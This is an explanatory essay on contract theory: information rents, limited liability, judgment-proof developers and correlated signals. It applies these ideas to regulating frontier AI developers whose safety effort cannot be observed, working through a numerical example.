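# Information rents in contracts with liable developers whose safety effort cannot be observed

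## The contract problem: a liable developer whose safety effort cannot be seen

An information rent is the profit that one party to a contract can keep because it knows or does something the other party cannot observe. The concept comes from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties with different interests and different information. In its basic model, a principal sets the terms of a task and an agent carries it out. In the textbook *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) trace the difficulty of contracting to conflicting objectives combined with private information. Both are necessary, because an agent who wanted what the principal wants would need no inducement, and a principal who could see everything could specify what the agent must do and enforce it.

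When the task is safety, the agent is a developer, meaning a firm whose product or activity can seriously harm other people. The principal is whoever sets the contract or rule and wants to avoid the harm, whether a regulator, a customer, an investor or an insurer. The developer can lower the probability of harm by doing costly work, known as care or safety effort. The principal cannot see whether the developer has done this work, and can recover money from the developer after a harm only up to a limit. The developer's rent is its expected gain from the contract, minus the cost of the work and the value of its next best option.

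Much of the literature has industrial accidents in mind. Hiriart and Thomas (2015), in *The Optimal Regulation of a Risky Monopoly*, mention oil spills, nuclear accidents, fires and contamination. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems are in a fairly similar position. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of these companies invest substantially in safety and security, but that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how they build, test and safeguard their systems. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers the same companies from the insurer's side. He separates a firm's activity level (how much of the risky business it does) from its care level (how cautiously it does it), and notes that insurers often find care harder to assess.

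### From offer to settlement

The parties move in a fixed order.

1. The principal offers a contract, or a regulator announces a rule.
2. The developer accepts or refuses. For a firm facing a regulator, refusing means staying out of the business.
3. The developer takes care or does not, and nobody else sees which.
4. An outside evaluator examines the product and reports a pass or a fail.
5. Harm occurs or does not.
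6. The parties settle: the principal pays what it owes, and the developer pays any damages or fines.

The timeline here follows Laffont and Martimort's for this kind of problem, except that theirs has no evaluation. They also assume that the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and that a court enforces whatever the two sides sign. The first assumption gives the principal all the bargaining power, so any profit the developer still makes must come from what the principal cannot see.

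By the time of settlement, a court can establish the evaluator's verdict and whether harm occurred. A contract can therefore specify up to four amounts, one for each combination.

### Why the contract cannot simply demand care

If a court could verify the developer's care, the contract could require it and deter any breach with a heavy penalty. The principal would pay exactly what that care costs, whatever the outcome. Laffont and Martimort use this case as their benchmark. Economists call its result the first best, and they call the best the principal can achieve without observing effort the second best.

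A contract clause requiring safety effort fails when nobody can prove a breach. Outcomes do not prove whether the developer took care, because they also depend on luck. A careful developer can have an accident, and a careless one can avoid one. If effort fully determined the outcome, a court could infer neglect from an accident, and hidden effort would not be a problem.

Some of what a developer does can be proved, and the parties can write that part into the contract, for example by requiring certain tests, logs or numbers of security staff. In the theory, "care" means the effort that cannot be proved. A company can spend money under the heading of safety without lowering any risk, and an outsider reading the accounts would not know. For frontier AI, this unprovable part is probably large. Brundage and colleagues point out that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and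 take expertise to interpret, and that public information seldom shows whether a company softened or withheld a bad finding. More generally, Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1968 that "the principal can never hope to completely check the agent's performance," a remark that Laffont and Martimort quote.

### The example and its three constraints

One numerical example is used throughout, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Care costs the developer 10 and cuts the probability of a harm of 400 from 10% to 5%. Expected harm therefore falls by 20, from 40 to 20, which exceeds the cost of care, so in the first best the developer takes care. An outside evaluator passes the product 90% of the time if the developer has taken care and 30% of the time if it has not. The developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares about the expected amount of money and not about how much that amount varies. Its next best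 option is worth zero.

The rent matters because the principal counts whatever it pays as a cost. A principal that valued the developer's money as highly as its own would consider only whether care is worth its cost, as Laffont and Martimort observe. Hiriart and Thomas take a middle position. Their regulator gives the firm's profit full weight but assumes that a dollar of public money costs society more than a dollar, so the only loss from the rent is the extra cost of public money. In the example, the whole rent is a loss to the principal. Since care saves 20 and costs 10, the principal can bear a rent of up to 10. Beyond that, it does better to pay nothing and accept the 10% risk.

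Any contract that gets the developer to take care must meet three conditions. To keep them simple, we set the evaluation aside for now. Let *N* be the amount the developer receives if no harm occurs and *H* the amount it receives if harm occurs. A negative amount means the developer pays.

- The incentive constraint makes care worth the developer's while: 0.95*N* + 0.05*H* − 10 ≥ 0.90*N* + 0.10*H*. This simplifies to *N* − *H* ≥ 200.
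- The participation constraint makes the contract worth accepting: 0.95*N* + 0.05*H* − 10 ≥ 0.
- The liable-wealth constraint limits the penalty: *H* ≥ −*W*, where *W* is the most that anyone can take from the developer after a bad outcome. The example treats *W* as the same whether or not the developer has spent the 10 on care.

The figure of 200 is the cost of care divided by the fall in the probability of harm, 10/0.05. Because care lowers that probability by only five percentage points, the developer must have 200 at stake in the outcome before care is worth its cost of 10. Hiriart and Thomas derive the same condition for the fine that a regulator must impose on a monopoly after an accident.

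The incentive constraint concerns only the gap between *N* and *H*. A customer could create the gap with a bonus of 200 for a harm-free record, a regulator could create it with a fine of 200 after a harm, or the two could split it. A risk-neutral developer responds to all of these the same way, but they cost the principal very different amounts. Liability lets part of the gap be a loss to the developer instead of a payment to it, and the developer's liable wealth determines how large that part can be.

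Liability also covers harm to people who have no contract with the developer. The victims in Hiriart and Thomas's model have no dealings with the firm, so they cannot bargain with it over safety, and the regulator has to set the terms on their behalf. In practice, several parties may have contracts with the same developer. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2005), for instance, studies a firm that answers to a regulator and also has a contract with a private stakeholder.

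A developer is judgment-proof if its liable wealth is smaller than the harm it can cause, which here means less than 400. A developer with liable wealth of 250 could not cover the full harm, but it could still be motivated to take care because it could lose the 200 that makes care worthwhile. Trout lists judgment-proofness among the distortions that weaken a firm's reasons to take care, alongside what he calls charity hazard, the prospect of a government bailout, which also caps what the firm stands to lose. A company that everyone expects the state to rescue may therefore have less liable wealth than its balance sheet suggests.

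### Two sources of rent

A developer can earn a rent in this setting for two different reasons, and writers do not always keep them apart.

Under hidden information, also called adverse selection, the developer knows something before signing that the principal does not, typically what care costs it. In Laffont and Martimort's basic model, a buyer orders goods from a firm whose unit cost is either low or high, and only the firm knows which. A low-cost firm can pose as a high-cost one and collect the price meant for the latter. To prevent this, the buyer must leave the low-cost firm a rent equal to the difference in unit cost times the quantity ordered from a high-cost firm. The high-cost firm earns no rent, and the buyer orders less from it than it would with full information, because a smaller order makes posing as high-cost less profitable. Similarly, a developer that can achieve the same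 care for 7 can present itself as one that needs 10.

This rent arises even without a cap on penalties, but it depends on when the developer learns its cost. If a risk-neutral developer learned its cost only after signing, the principal could set terms that left the developer no expected profit, provided the developer could bear the loss when its cost turned out to be high.

The other reason is hidden action, or moral hazard, in which the developer, as the agent, makes a choice that the principal cannot observe, here whether to take care. In the standard model, hidden action produces a rent only when there is also a limit on what the developer can lose. *Providing Certainty* (2026) explains that without such a limit, the principal can lower the agent's pay by the same amount after every outcome, which removes the agent's profit without changing the incentive. This rule does not hold for every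 relationship with hidden effort. In the paper's own model, which differs from the standard one, the agent can earn a rent even without limited liability.

Both gains are loosely called information rents, since neither would exist if the principal could see everything. Specialists tend to use the term more strictly. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas use "information rent" for what agents gain from private information. Hiriart and Thomas include both gains in one model and call them the "informational rent" and the "limited liability rent". Hiriart and Martimort (2004) call the gain from hidden safety care a moral hazard rent.

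The distinction matters in practice because the informational rent and the limited liability rent do not simply add up. In Hiriart and Thomas's model, a monopoly has private knowledge of its efficiency and chooses both how hard to work at cutting production costs and a level of safety care that the regulator cannot see. The result depends on how the limited liability rent changes as the firm works harder at cutting costs. If the rent stays constant, the regulator faces the ordinary hidden-information problem, and the limited liability rent does not affect the trade-off. If it rises, the regulator concedes no informational rent, because the limited liability rent is enough by itself to make the firm take part, take care and reveal its type. If it falls, most types of firm collect both rents.

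The wealth a developer has available to pay damages can also be private information. Mondello (2012) compares strict liability with and without a cap when the regulator knows neither the operator's wealth nor its efficiency in taking care, and finds that the capped regime is more efficient but leaves the operator an informational rent. In the running example, both sides know that care costs 10, so hidden action is the only source of rent.

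### How much an observation reveals about care

Because the contract cannot refer to care, it has to rely on signals, which are observations that the parties can write into it and whose probability depends on what the developer did. The evidence ratio, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, measures how informative a signal is. It is the probability of an event if the developer took care, divided by its probability if the developer did not. A ratio of 1 means that the event gives no information about care. The further the ratio is above 1, the stronger the evidence of care, and the closer it is to zero, the stronger the evidence of neglect.

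The likelihood ratio of care to neglect is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, for "no harm" and 0.90/0.30, or 3, for "pass". An observer who initially thought care and neglect equally likely would put the probability of care at 51% after a harm-free period and 75% after a pass. A harm-free period is weak evidence of care because accidents are rare either way.

Unlike that observer, the principal already expects care, because it designed the contract to make care worthwhile for the developer. It uses the evidence ratio to compare what a careful and a careless developer would collect under the same terms. If the principal rewards a pass, a careless developer would collect an average of 33 cents for every dollar that a careful one would. If it rewards the absence of harm, the careless developer would collect about 95 cents. Laffont and Martimort use a slightly different measure. They subtract the event's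 probability without care from its probability with care, then divide by the probability with care. The result equals one minus the reciprocal of the evidence ratio (0.67 for a pass, 0.05 for no harm) and ranks events in the same order.

The example also assumes that the evaluator's verdict and the harm are independent given effort. Someone who already knew whether the developer had taken care would learn nothing more from the verdict about whether harm will follow. So the evaluation does not uncover the fault that would have caused the accident, and a fail does not delay the launch, although real evaluations sometimes uncover faults and delay launches. The assumption separates an evaluation's value as evidence from its value as a safety measure, and it allows the ratios to be multiplied.

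| Observed event | Probability with care | Probability without care | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Harm | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Pass | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Fail | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Pass, no harm | 0.855 | 0.27 | 3.17 |
| Pass, then harm | 0.045 | 0.03 | 1.50 |
| Fail, no harm | 0.095 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Fail, then harm | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

These numbers depend on the evaluator being honest and on the developer being able to change its odds of passing only by taking care. Current practice in AI gives some reason to doubt the second condition, since Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. If the odds do hold, a pass is much stronger evidence of care than the accident record. A developer that passed and then had an accident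 is more likely to have taken care than one about which the principal knows only that it had no accident.

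## 1979 to 1986: why full liability leaves no rent and limited wealth creates one

If the developer is risk-neutral and rich enough to pay for any harm it causes, the principal can get efficient care at cost without observing it. The developer takes on the whole financial result, good or bad, and a fixed payment divides the gains between the two sides. Economists call this arrangement "selling the firm".

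### Selling the firm

In the running example, suppose the developer must pay the full 400 whenever harm occurs. Without care, it expects to pay 40 in damages. With care, it expects to pay 20 in damages and spends 10 on the work, so it takes care and saves 10. Because the damages equal the harm, this choice also costs society least, and nobody needs to check what the developer did.

Full liability determines whether the developer takes care, but who keeps the profit depends on the fixed fee the developer pays the principal. Suppose the right to run the business is worth 100 to the developer before it pays for care or damages, and under full liability it expects to keep 70 after paying for them. The principal can then charge 70 for a licence, leaving the developer no rent. The fee does not affect the decision about care, because the developer owes the same amount however much care it takes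 and whether or not harm occurs.

In the running example the developer has no other income from the activity, so the principal pays a fixed sum of 30 up front instead of receiving one. The developer pays 400 if harm occurs. Before the cost of care, the developer ends up with 30 in a period without harm and −370 in a period with harm. The principal pays 30 and recovers 20 on average, so care costs the principal 10, which is the first-best cost.

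A smaller stake would also work, since the incentive constraint requires the developer's payoffs in the two outcomes to differ by only 200. With a fixed payment of 20 and a fine of 200, the developer ends up with 20 or −180. The expected payoff is 10, which equals the cost of care.

These contracts require a developer that is risk-neutral, can make the required payments, and agrees with the principal about the probabilities. Economists have since dropped each of these assumptions.

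In 1979, Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* and Steven Shavell's *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* worked out what happens when the agent dislikes risk. Selling the firm then becomes expensive, because the agent wants extra pay for facing a large loss. A fixed payment would spare the agent the risk but remove its reason to take care. The best contract ties the agent's pay to the outcome without making it bear all of the risk. If the developer in the example wanted an extra 5 to accept a 5% chance of losing 200, care would cost the principal 15. The extra 5 is not a rent, because it only makes up for the risk and leaves the developer no better off than if it had refused the contract.

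### Developers who cannot pay

In *Limited Liability Contracts between Principal and Agent* (1983), David Sappington studied a risk-neutral agent who signs a contract before learning how productive its effort will be. If the agent's losses were unlimited, the principal could sell it the firm. When they are limited, the principal cannot make the agent bear the full losses from bad luck, and the best contract produces efficient effort only in the most productive circumstances.

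Laffont and Martimort classify this work as hidden information. Their version again has a buyer and a supplier whose unit cost is low or high, but the supplier now learns its cost only after signing. It shows how a rent appears as the limit on the supplier's liability tightens. Suppose, for example, that the two costs are equally likely and differ by 1 per unit, and that the buyer would ideally order 100 units from a high-cost supplier. A low-cost supplier must then earn 100 more than a high-cost one.

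- If the supplier can lose 50 or more, the buyer sets its profit at +50 when costs are low and −50 when they are high. The supplier expects no profit, and the order is efficient.
- If the supplier can lose only 40, the buyer cuts the high-cost order to 80. The profits become +40 and −40, so there is still no rent, but the order is too small.
- At some point, say an order of 60, further cuts cost the buyer more than they save. A supplier that can lose only 20 then earns +40 or −20, an expected rent of 10.

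Below that point, each dollar the supplier cannot lose adds a dollar to its rent. Laffont and Martimort note that a limit on the agent's losses acts like infinite risk aversion below that limit, because both make it costly for the principal to let the agent's profit vary. However, a risk-averse agent receives only compensation for the risk, whereas an agent with very little to lose makes a profit.

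The direction of the distortion depends on what is limited. If the limit applies to the supplier's profit after costs, the buyer orders too little, as above. If it applies only to the payment, without counting the supplier's costs, Laffont and Martimort find that the buyer orders too much. A larger order comes with a larger payment, from which the buyer can deduct more.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell studied the same shortage of wealth in accident law, where nobody pays the injurer to be careful. He showed that injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause have too little reason to take care or buy liability insurance, and too much reason to engage in risky activities.

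The example shows all three effects. Care reduces the probability of harm by five percentage points, so it saves the developer 5% of its liable wealth in expected damages. A developer with 150 would save only 7.5 by spending 10, so it takes no care. Fines alone induce care only if liable wealth is at least 200, however high the legal damages are. A developer with 100 expects to pay only 10 in damages if it takes no care, so it will enter any business that earns it more than 10, even though the activity costs society at least 30 in harm and care. Full insurance against damages would cost this developer 40 if the insurer expected no care, while it expects to pay only 10 without insurance.

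The wealth a developer needs depends on how much care costs relative to what it saves. Here care costs 10 and saves 20, so the developer needs a stake of 200, half of the harm. If care cost 2, a stake of 40 would be enough, and if it cost 19, the developer would need 380. Limited wealth is therefore most likely to prevent care when care is barely worth its cost. If the developer can choose how much care to take, any stake smaller than the full harm reduces care somewhat.

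### The price of care when harm is the only signal

A principal that can offer rewards as well as fines can still create the gap of 200 for a poor developer. Since each dollar it takes after a harm saves it a dollar of reward, the cheapest contract takes everything it can after a harm, *H* = −*W*, and makes up the rest with a reward for no harm, *N* = 200 − *W*. With care, the principal's expected payment is

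0.95 × (200 − *W*) − 0.05 × *W* = 190 − *W*.

Subtracting the 10 that care costs leaves the developer a rent of 180 − *W*, which reaches zero when liable wealth is 180. Above that, the principal keeps the payment at 20 and the loss at 180, since the developer would refuse anything worse. The threshold is 180 here, compared with 200 under fines alone, because the developer can also lose the payment of 20.

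| Liable wealth | Received after no harm | Received after harm | Principal's expected payment | Rent | Worth it to save 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 190 | 180 | No |
| 100 | 100 | −100 | 90 | 80 | No |
| 170 | 30 | −170 | 20 | 10 | Break-even |
| 175 | 25 | −175 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| 180 or more | 20 | −180 | 10 | 0 | Yes |

The rent is so large because a careless developer would usually collect the reward too. A developer with no liable wealth that takes no care still gets through 90% of periods without a harm, so it collects 180 on average. To make care worthwhile, the contract must leave a careful developer at least that much after the cost of care. The rent equals the cost of care divided by one less than the rewarded event's evidence ratio, minus liable wealth. For a harm-free period the ratio is 19/18, or about 1.06, so with no liable wealth the rent is 10 divided by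 1/18, or 180.

If the developer has no liable wealth, the principal would have to pay 190 on average for care that saves 20, so it does not buy care. In this example, the principal pays a rent only when the developer's liable wealth is between 170 and 180. Below 170, the developer gets no rent and takes no care, and society loses the net gain of 10 that care would have brought. If the harm were 4,000 instead of 400, care would save 200, and the principal would pay 190 for work that costs 10, even if the developer had no liable wealth.

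A regulator that counts the firm's profit as a benefit would also be more willing to pay for care. Suppose, as in Hiriart and Thomas's model, that the rent's only social cost is the extra cost of raising public money. If that were 5 cents on the dollar, paying 190 would cost an extra 9.5, just under the net gain of 10, so the regulator would pay for care even from a developer with no wealth.

Selling the firm to the developer removes the rent only if the developer can pay for it. If the principal charges 180 up front for the right to earn the 200 reward, a developer that can pay has 180 to lose, so its liable wealth was not zero to begin with.

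The prospect of future business can partly substitute for wealth. Laffont and Martimort describe a model by Bolton and Sharfstein (1990), in which a lender finances a borrower who has no cash and whose profits the lender cannot observe. The lender cannot fine the borrower, but it can refuse to finance the next project if the borrower reports a low profit. This threat lets the lender collect more, but it sometimes means abandoning a project worth funding. Similarly, a regulator that can withdraw a licence worth 100 to the developer needs only another 100 in fines or rewards. But it would have to withdraw the licence after every harm, and harm still occurs 5% of the time when the developer takes care.

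### Rare catastrophes

Now suppose the harm is much rarer, with a probability of 0.2% without care and 0.1% with it. Care still costs 10 and halves the risk. The gap between the two payments must now be 10/0.001 = 10,000, or ten billion dollars. A developer with no liable wealth would collect this reward 99.8% of the time without taking care, so its rent is 9,980. If the harm is 20,000, care reduces the expected loss by 20, as before, but the principal pays 9,990 on average to get that reduction.

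Harm is twice as likely without care, as in the original example, so it is equally strong evidence of neglect. A developer with 9,980 to lose would take care in return for a fixed payment of 20 and a fine of 10,000 for harm, and would earn no rent. If the developer cannot pay such a fine, the principal has to reward harm-free periods instead. These are weak evidence of care because they are almost equally likely without it, with an evidence ratio of 0.999/0.998, or about 1.001.

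A long safety record does not help much either. In the original example, if the developer makes the same choice about care in every period and the periods are independent, about 20 harm-free periods provide as much evidence of care as one pass from the outside evaluator. With the rare harm, it takes about 1,100. A record of avoiding catastrophes is therefore nearly useless as a basis for rewards, which makes a signal other than the harm itself, of the kind Holmström considered in 1979, more valuable.

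### Optimistic developers and the release of AI systems

Even a developer with enough wealth may not respond to liability as the principal expects, because it may disagree about the risk. In the main example, suppose the developer believes care lowers the probability of harm only from 2% to 1%. Under full liability for the 400, it expects care to save it 4 in damages, so it does not spend the 10 that care costs. To take care, it would need 1,000 at stake instead of 200. A principal that does not know what the developer believes cannot tell how large to make the penalty.

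This disagreement is the main obstacle to liability in a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their model has one developer, a population of households and two periods. In the first period, the developer decides how many people may use an AI system. The system benefits the people who buy it but may harm everyone, and the harm grows with the number of users. A limited release, which the economists call beta testing, may produce public information about the harm, and more testers make this more likely. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

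Without regulation, the developer bears at most its own small share of the harm and releases too many systems. Suppose the state charges it for all the harm that occurs. If the developer and society hold the same beliefs, the developer makes the choices that are best for society, as an agent does when the principal sells it the firm. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects to be charged less than society expects and releases systems that society would hold back. A developer convinced that there will be no harm releases its systems under any liability rule.

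The regulator could instead charge the expected harm in advance, based on its own beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax can reach the best outcome only if it is adjusted for the developer's beliefs. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, they have a reason to feign pessimism, because pessimists pay less. A single tax rate for all developers can still lead to the right second-period decision by taxing away all the revenue from a harmful system. In the first period, however, that rate has to suit both optimists and pessimists, so the number of testers is generally wrong.

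Limited liability is another reason why making developers pay for realised harm fails. Guerreiro and colleagues analyse it separately, assuming that everyone agrees about the risk and that the developer can never pay more in a period than its sales in that period. Others bear any harm beyond that limit, so the developer's expected payoff exceeds the social value of the release by the expected amount of that excess harm. The developer may therefore release a risky system at once, without testing. Charging for expected harm in advance works better. It leads to the right decision in the second period, because a system is not worth releasing if the charge would exceed the developer's revenue. But in the first period the developer still tests on too many people, because the limited charge does not cover all the harm the test may cause.

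Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles gave limited liability a larger role in the first version of their paper (2023). They found that liability would achieve the best outcome unless developers had limited liability, and proposed combining liability with mandatory testing. By the 2025 version, they had made differing beliefs central and replaced liability with regulatory approval.

The current proposal has two stages. In the first, the regulator compares the expected benefit of each additional user with the expected harm to everyone else. If the benefit is larger, it allows full release. If not, it allows a test with a limited number of users, weighing the value of what the test may reveal against the harm it may do. In the second stage, the regulator uses the results to approve full release or order a withdrawal.

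The regulator does not need to know what developers believe, because every developer in the model would like to test on more people than the limit allows, so all of them test on the maximum. The policy also works even when developers can pay only limited damages, since it does not rely on collecting them. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example of a developer choosing to limit its own release.

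This success depends partly on the model's assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so an optimistic developer is always wrong in the model. Releases must also be reversible. If they are not, the policy reduces to allowing or forbidding release, and testing plays no part. The model also assumes that the test result is public and that the developer cannot distort it.

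The proposal also addresses a different decision from the one in the running example. A regulator can count users and limit their number, but it cannot see whether the developer has taken care. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the test produces information that neither side has at the start, and there is no hidden safety effort. In the running example, a regulator could forbid the product or restrict its use, but a developer with little to lose would still have no reason to spend the 10 on care.

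## 1979 to 1992: the claim that a correlated signal removes the rent

A harm-free record shows so little about care that a principal has reason to look for other evidence to write into the contract. Between 1979 and 1992, economists showed that when effort is hidden, any signal that is informative about it can improve the contract, however noisy the signal is. They also showed that when the developer has private information, such as what care costs it, a signal only slightly correlated with that information has a stronger effect: it lets the principal take the whole rent, as long as the developer can bear any loss.

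### Holmström's test for a useful signal

The result on hidden action comes from Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, and economists call it the informativeness principle. Suppose a principal already pays according to an outcome *x* and could also observe a signal *y*. Write *f*(*x*, *y*, *a*) for the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together when the agent's effort is *a*. The signal is worthless if this probability splits into two factors,

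*f*(*x*, *y*, *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*, *a*),

and valuable if it does not. Effort appears only in the second factor, which does not contain *y*. When the equation holds, someone who knows the outcome learns nothing more about effort from the signal. When it fails, a contract that uses the signal can make both sides better off. Shavell independently proved that informative signals help.

In the running example, the evaluator's verdict changes the evidence ratio whether or not harm occurs, so it belongs in the contract. The size of the harm may not belong there. Suppose a harm costs 300 or 500 with equal probability, whether or not the developer took care. The evidence ratio is then 0.5 for either amount, so the developer should lose the same sum after both. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström applies this reasoning to burglary insurance. If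 precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglar takes, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and pay for the rest.

A signal can also be useful because it contains information about luck. In Holmström's 1979 example, a repairman looks after a machine that can also fail because of a part he does not control. Learning which part failed gives the owner no direct information about the repairman's effort, but it changes what the owner can infer about that effort from the breakdown.

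Surprisingly, noise alone never makes a signal useless under this principle. Suppose the principal adds a side bet to the harm-based contract, paying the developer 1 after a pass and charging it 9 after a fail. The bet's expected value to the developer is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 with care and 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 without it. The bet therefore provides 6 of the 10 that the developer must gain from taking care, so the principal can cut the gap between the payments after no harm and after harm from 200 to 80. Even with a much worse evaluator, a small enough bet would add almost no risk while letting the principal remove some of the risk elsewhere in the contract.

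A rough calculation shows how much this saves. In the earlier example, a developer that disliked risk wanted an extra 5 to accept a 5% chance of losing 200. Suppose this extra pay is proportional to the variance of the payment. Among all contracts that make care worth 10 in expected payments, the one with the lowest variance pays the developer 11.6 after a pass without harm and 10.8 after a pass with harm. It charges the developer 3.2 after a fail without harm and 20.5 after a fail with harm. The extra pay for risk drops from 5 to about 0.06. (The calculation is rough because it ignores that a careless developer would bear a different risk.)

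Almost all of this saving comes from the verdict. Adding the harm record to a contract that already uses the verdict would save only about $4,000 more. So a signal can pass Holmström's test and still be worth almost nothing, and Holmström pointed out that his result does not measure a signal's value.

The saving also depends on the developer disliking risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring a risk-neutral agent brings no gain, because selling the firm to the agent already solves the incentive problem.

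Holmström's proof relies on a shortcut, the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent would not gain from slightly more or less effort. *The Informativeness Principle without the First-Order Approach* (2018) gives a condition that also covers large changes in effort. Its introduction reports that economists regard the informativeness principle as the most robust result on moral hazard.

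### A side bet on an outside estimate

Under hidden information, where a rent arises even without a cap on penalties, a signal can be valuable even if the developer is risk-neutral.

In a variant of the example, the principal can see whether the developer takes care but not what care costs. Care costs 10 for half of all developers and 30 for the other half, and each developer knows its own cost before signing. The harm is also 2,000 instead of 400, so care saves 100 and is worth taking at either cost.

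Without a signal, the principal's best option is to offer a single price. At a price of 10, only the cheap developers accept, and the principal gains 90 half the time, or 45 on average. At 30, every developer accepts and the principal gains 70, so it offers 30, and a cheap developer earns a rent of 20 by claiming to be costly.

Now let an outsider estimate the cost of care after the parties have signed. The estimate reads "costly" 60% of the time for a costly developer and 40% of the time for a cheap one. A developer that says its cost is 10 receives 10. A developer that says its cost is 30 receives 30 and must also accept a side bet, in which it gains 40 if the estimate reads "costly" and loses 60 if it reads "cheap". The expected value of the bet depends on whether the claim is true:

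- For an honest costly developer, it is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0.
- For a cheap developer that lies, it is 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 60 = −20.

By lying, the cheap developer gains 20 in pay but loses 20 in the bet, so its rent vanishes. With slightly larger stakes, it would lose money by lying. The costly developer has no reason to claim a cost of 10, since the payment would not cover its work. The principal pays the cheap developer 10 and the costly one 30, which is what care costs each of them.

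The contract works even though the estimate is wrong 40% of the time, because low-cost and high-cost developers expect different estimates and each chooses its contract before the estimate arrives. Under these terms no developer lies, so the contract does not need the estimate to catch liars, and every developer that loses 60 has told the truth.

To see how the stakes depend on the estimate, let *p* be the probability of a "costly" reading for a costly developer, *q* the probability for a cheap one, and Δ the difference in cost. Then:

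gain = Δ(1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*), loss = Δ*p*/(*p* − *q*).

Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design*, trace this pair of formulas to Riordan and Sappington. The gain and the loss add up to Δ/(*p* − *q*), which is 20/0.2 = 100 in the example. The gap of 200 needed to motivate hidden care came from a similar division, 10/0.05. In both cases, the less the odds of the observed outcome depend on what is hidden, the larger the gap between payments has to be.

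| "Costly" reading for a costly developer | "Costly" reading for a cheap developer | Gain on "costly" | Loss on "cheap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 60% | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 55% | 45% | 90 | 110 |
| 51% | 49% | 490 | 510 |
| 50.1% | 49.9% | 4,990 | 5,010 |
| 50% | 50% | No bet works | No bet works |

In every row but the last, an honest developer breaks even on the bet, a low-cost developer that lies expects to lose 20, and the principal's average payment equals the average cost of care, which is 20. A weaker correlation raises the stakes of the bet but not the principal's expected cost.

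### Crémer and McLean's auctions

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean developed the idea for auctions, where each bidder knows what the object is worth to it and the seller does not. If bidders' values are correlated, the other bidders' offers provide a signal of each bidder's value. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985) gave sufficient conditions for the seller to take the full surplus (the whole gain from the sale). *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) identified exactly when a seller can earn as much as if it knew every bidder's value.

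An auction with two bidders illustrates the method. Each bidder values the object at 10 or 30 with equal probability, and their values match 60% of the time. The seller runs a second-price auction, in which the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so each bidder does best to bid its true value. A bidder with a value of 30 faces a low-value rival 40% of the time and gains 20 when it does, so its expected profit is 8. A bidder with a value of 10 has an expected profit of zero.

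Before the bidding, the seller makes each bidder choose between two entry fees. One is a flat 8. The other charges the bidder 24 if the rival bids high and pays the bidder 16 if the rival bids low. A low bidder meets a high rival 40% of the time, so the variable fee costs it 0.4 × 24 − 0.6 × 16 = 0 on average, and it chooses that one. The same fee would cost a high bidder 0.6 × 24 − 0.4 × 16 = 8 on average, so a high bidder expects to pay 8 either way, which leaves it no profit on average. The seller collects an average of 24, compared with 16 from the auction alone, and this equals the average value of the object to whichever bidder values it more. But a bidder with a value of 10 sometimes pays 24 and doesn't get the object.

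### Why almost any correlation is enough

The bets must be fair to one type of developer or bidder and unfavourable to every other. For each type *i*, let **p**ᵢ be the list of probabilities it assigns to the possible readings of the signal. Crémer and McLean's condition, as McAfee and Reny restate it, is

**p**ᵢ ∉ co{**p**ₖ : *k* ≠ *i*},

where "co" stands for the set of all weighted averages of the lists inside the braces. In words, no type's list of odds may equal a weighted average of the other types' lists. If the condition holds, geometry guarantees a bet that costs type *i* nothing on average and costs each of the others something. The principal can then multiply the stakes until the expected cost exceeds whatever the others could gain by lying. Danau and Vinella cite a stricter version, linear independence, under which no list can be built from the others even with negative weights.

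With two types and two readings, the condition fails only if *p* and *q* are exactly equal. With more types, and at least as many readings as types, it fails only if the probabilities satisfy some exact equation, which almost any tiny change to one of them would break. Economists therefore say that the result holds "generically". The strength of the correlation affects only the size of the bets. An auction in which every bidder has the same list of possible values has enough readings, because each rival can reveal as many values as the bidder might have.

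Riordan and Sappington's *Optimal Contracts with Public Ex Post Information* (1988) studies a buyer and a single seller whose costs are private, where a public signal arrives after they sign the contract. The outside estimate of the developer's cost is such a signal. In the 2018 version of their paper, Danau and Vinella list an audit and the performance of another firm in a similar business as typical sources.

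Riordan and Sappington also found that a signal with two readings can remove the rent of three types if their costs are suitably spaced. Suppose care costs 10, 15 or 30, and the estimate reads "costly" 40%, 50% and 60% of the time respectively. Crémer and McLean's condition fails because the middle developer's probability is halfway between the other two. A developer that claims a cost of 15 gains *B* on "costly" and loses *B* on "cheap", which averages to zero if its cost really is 15.

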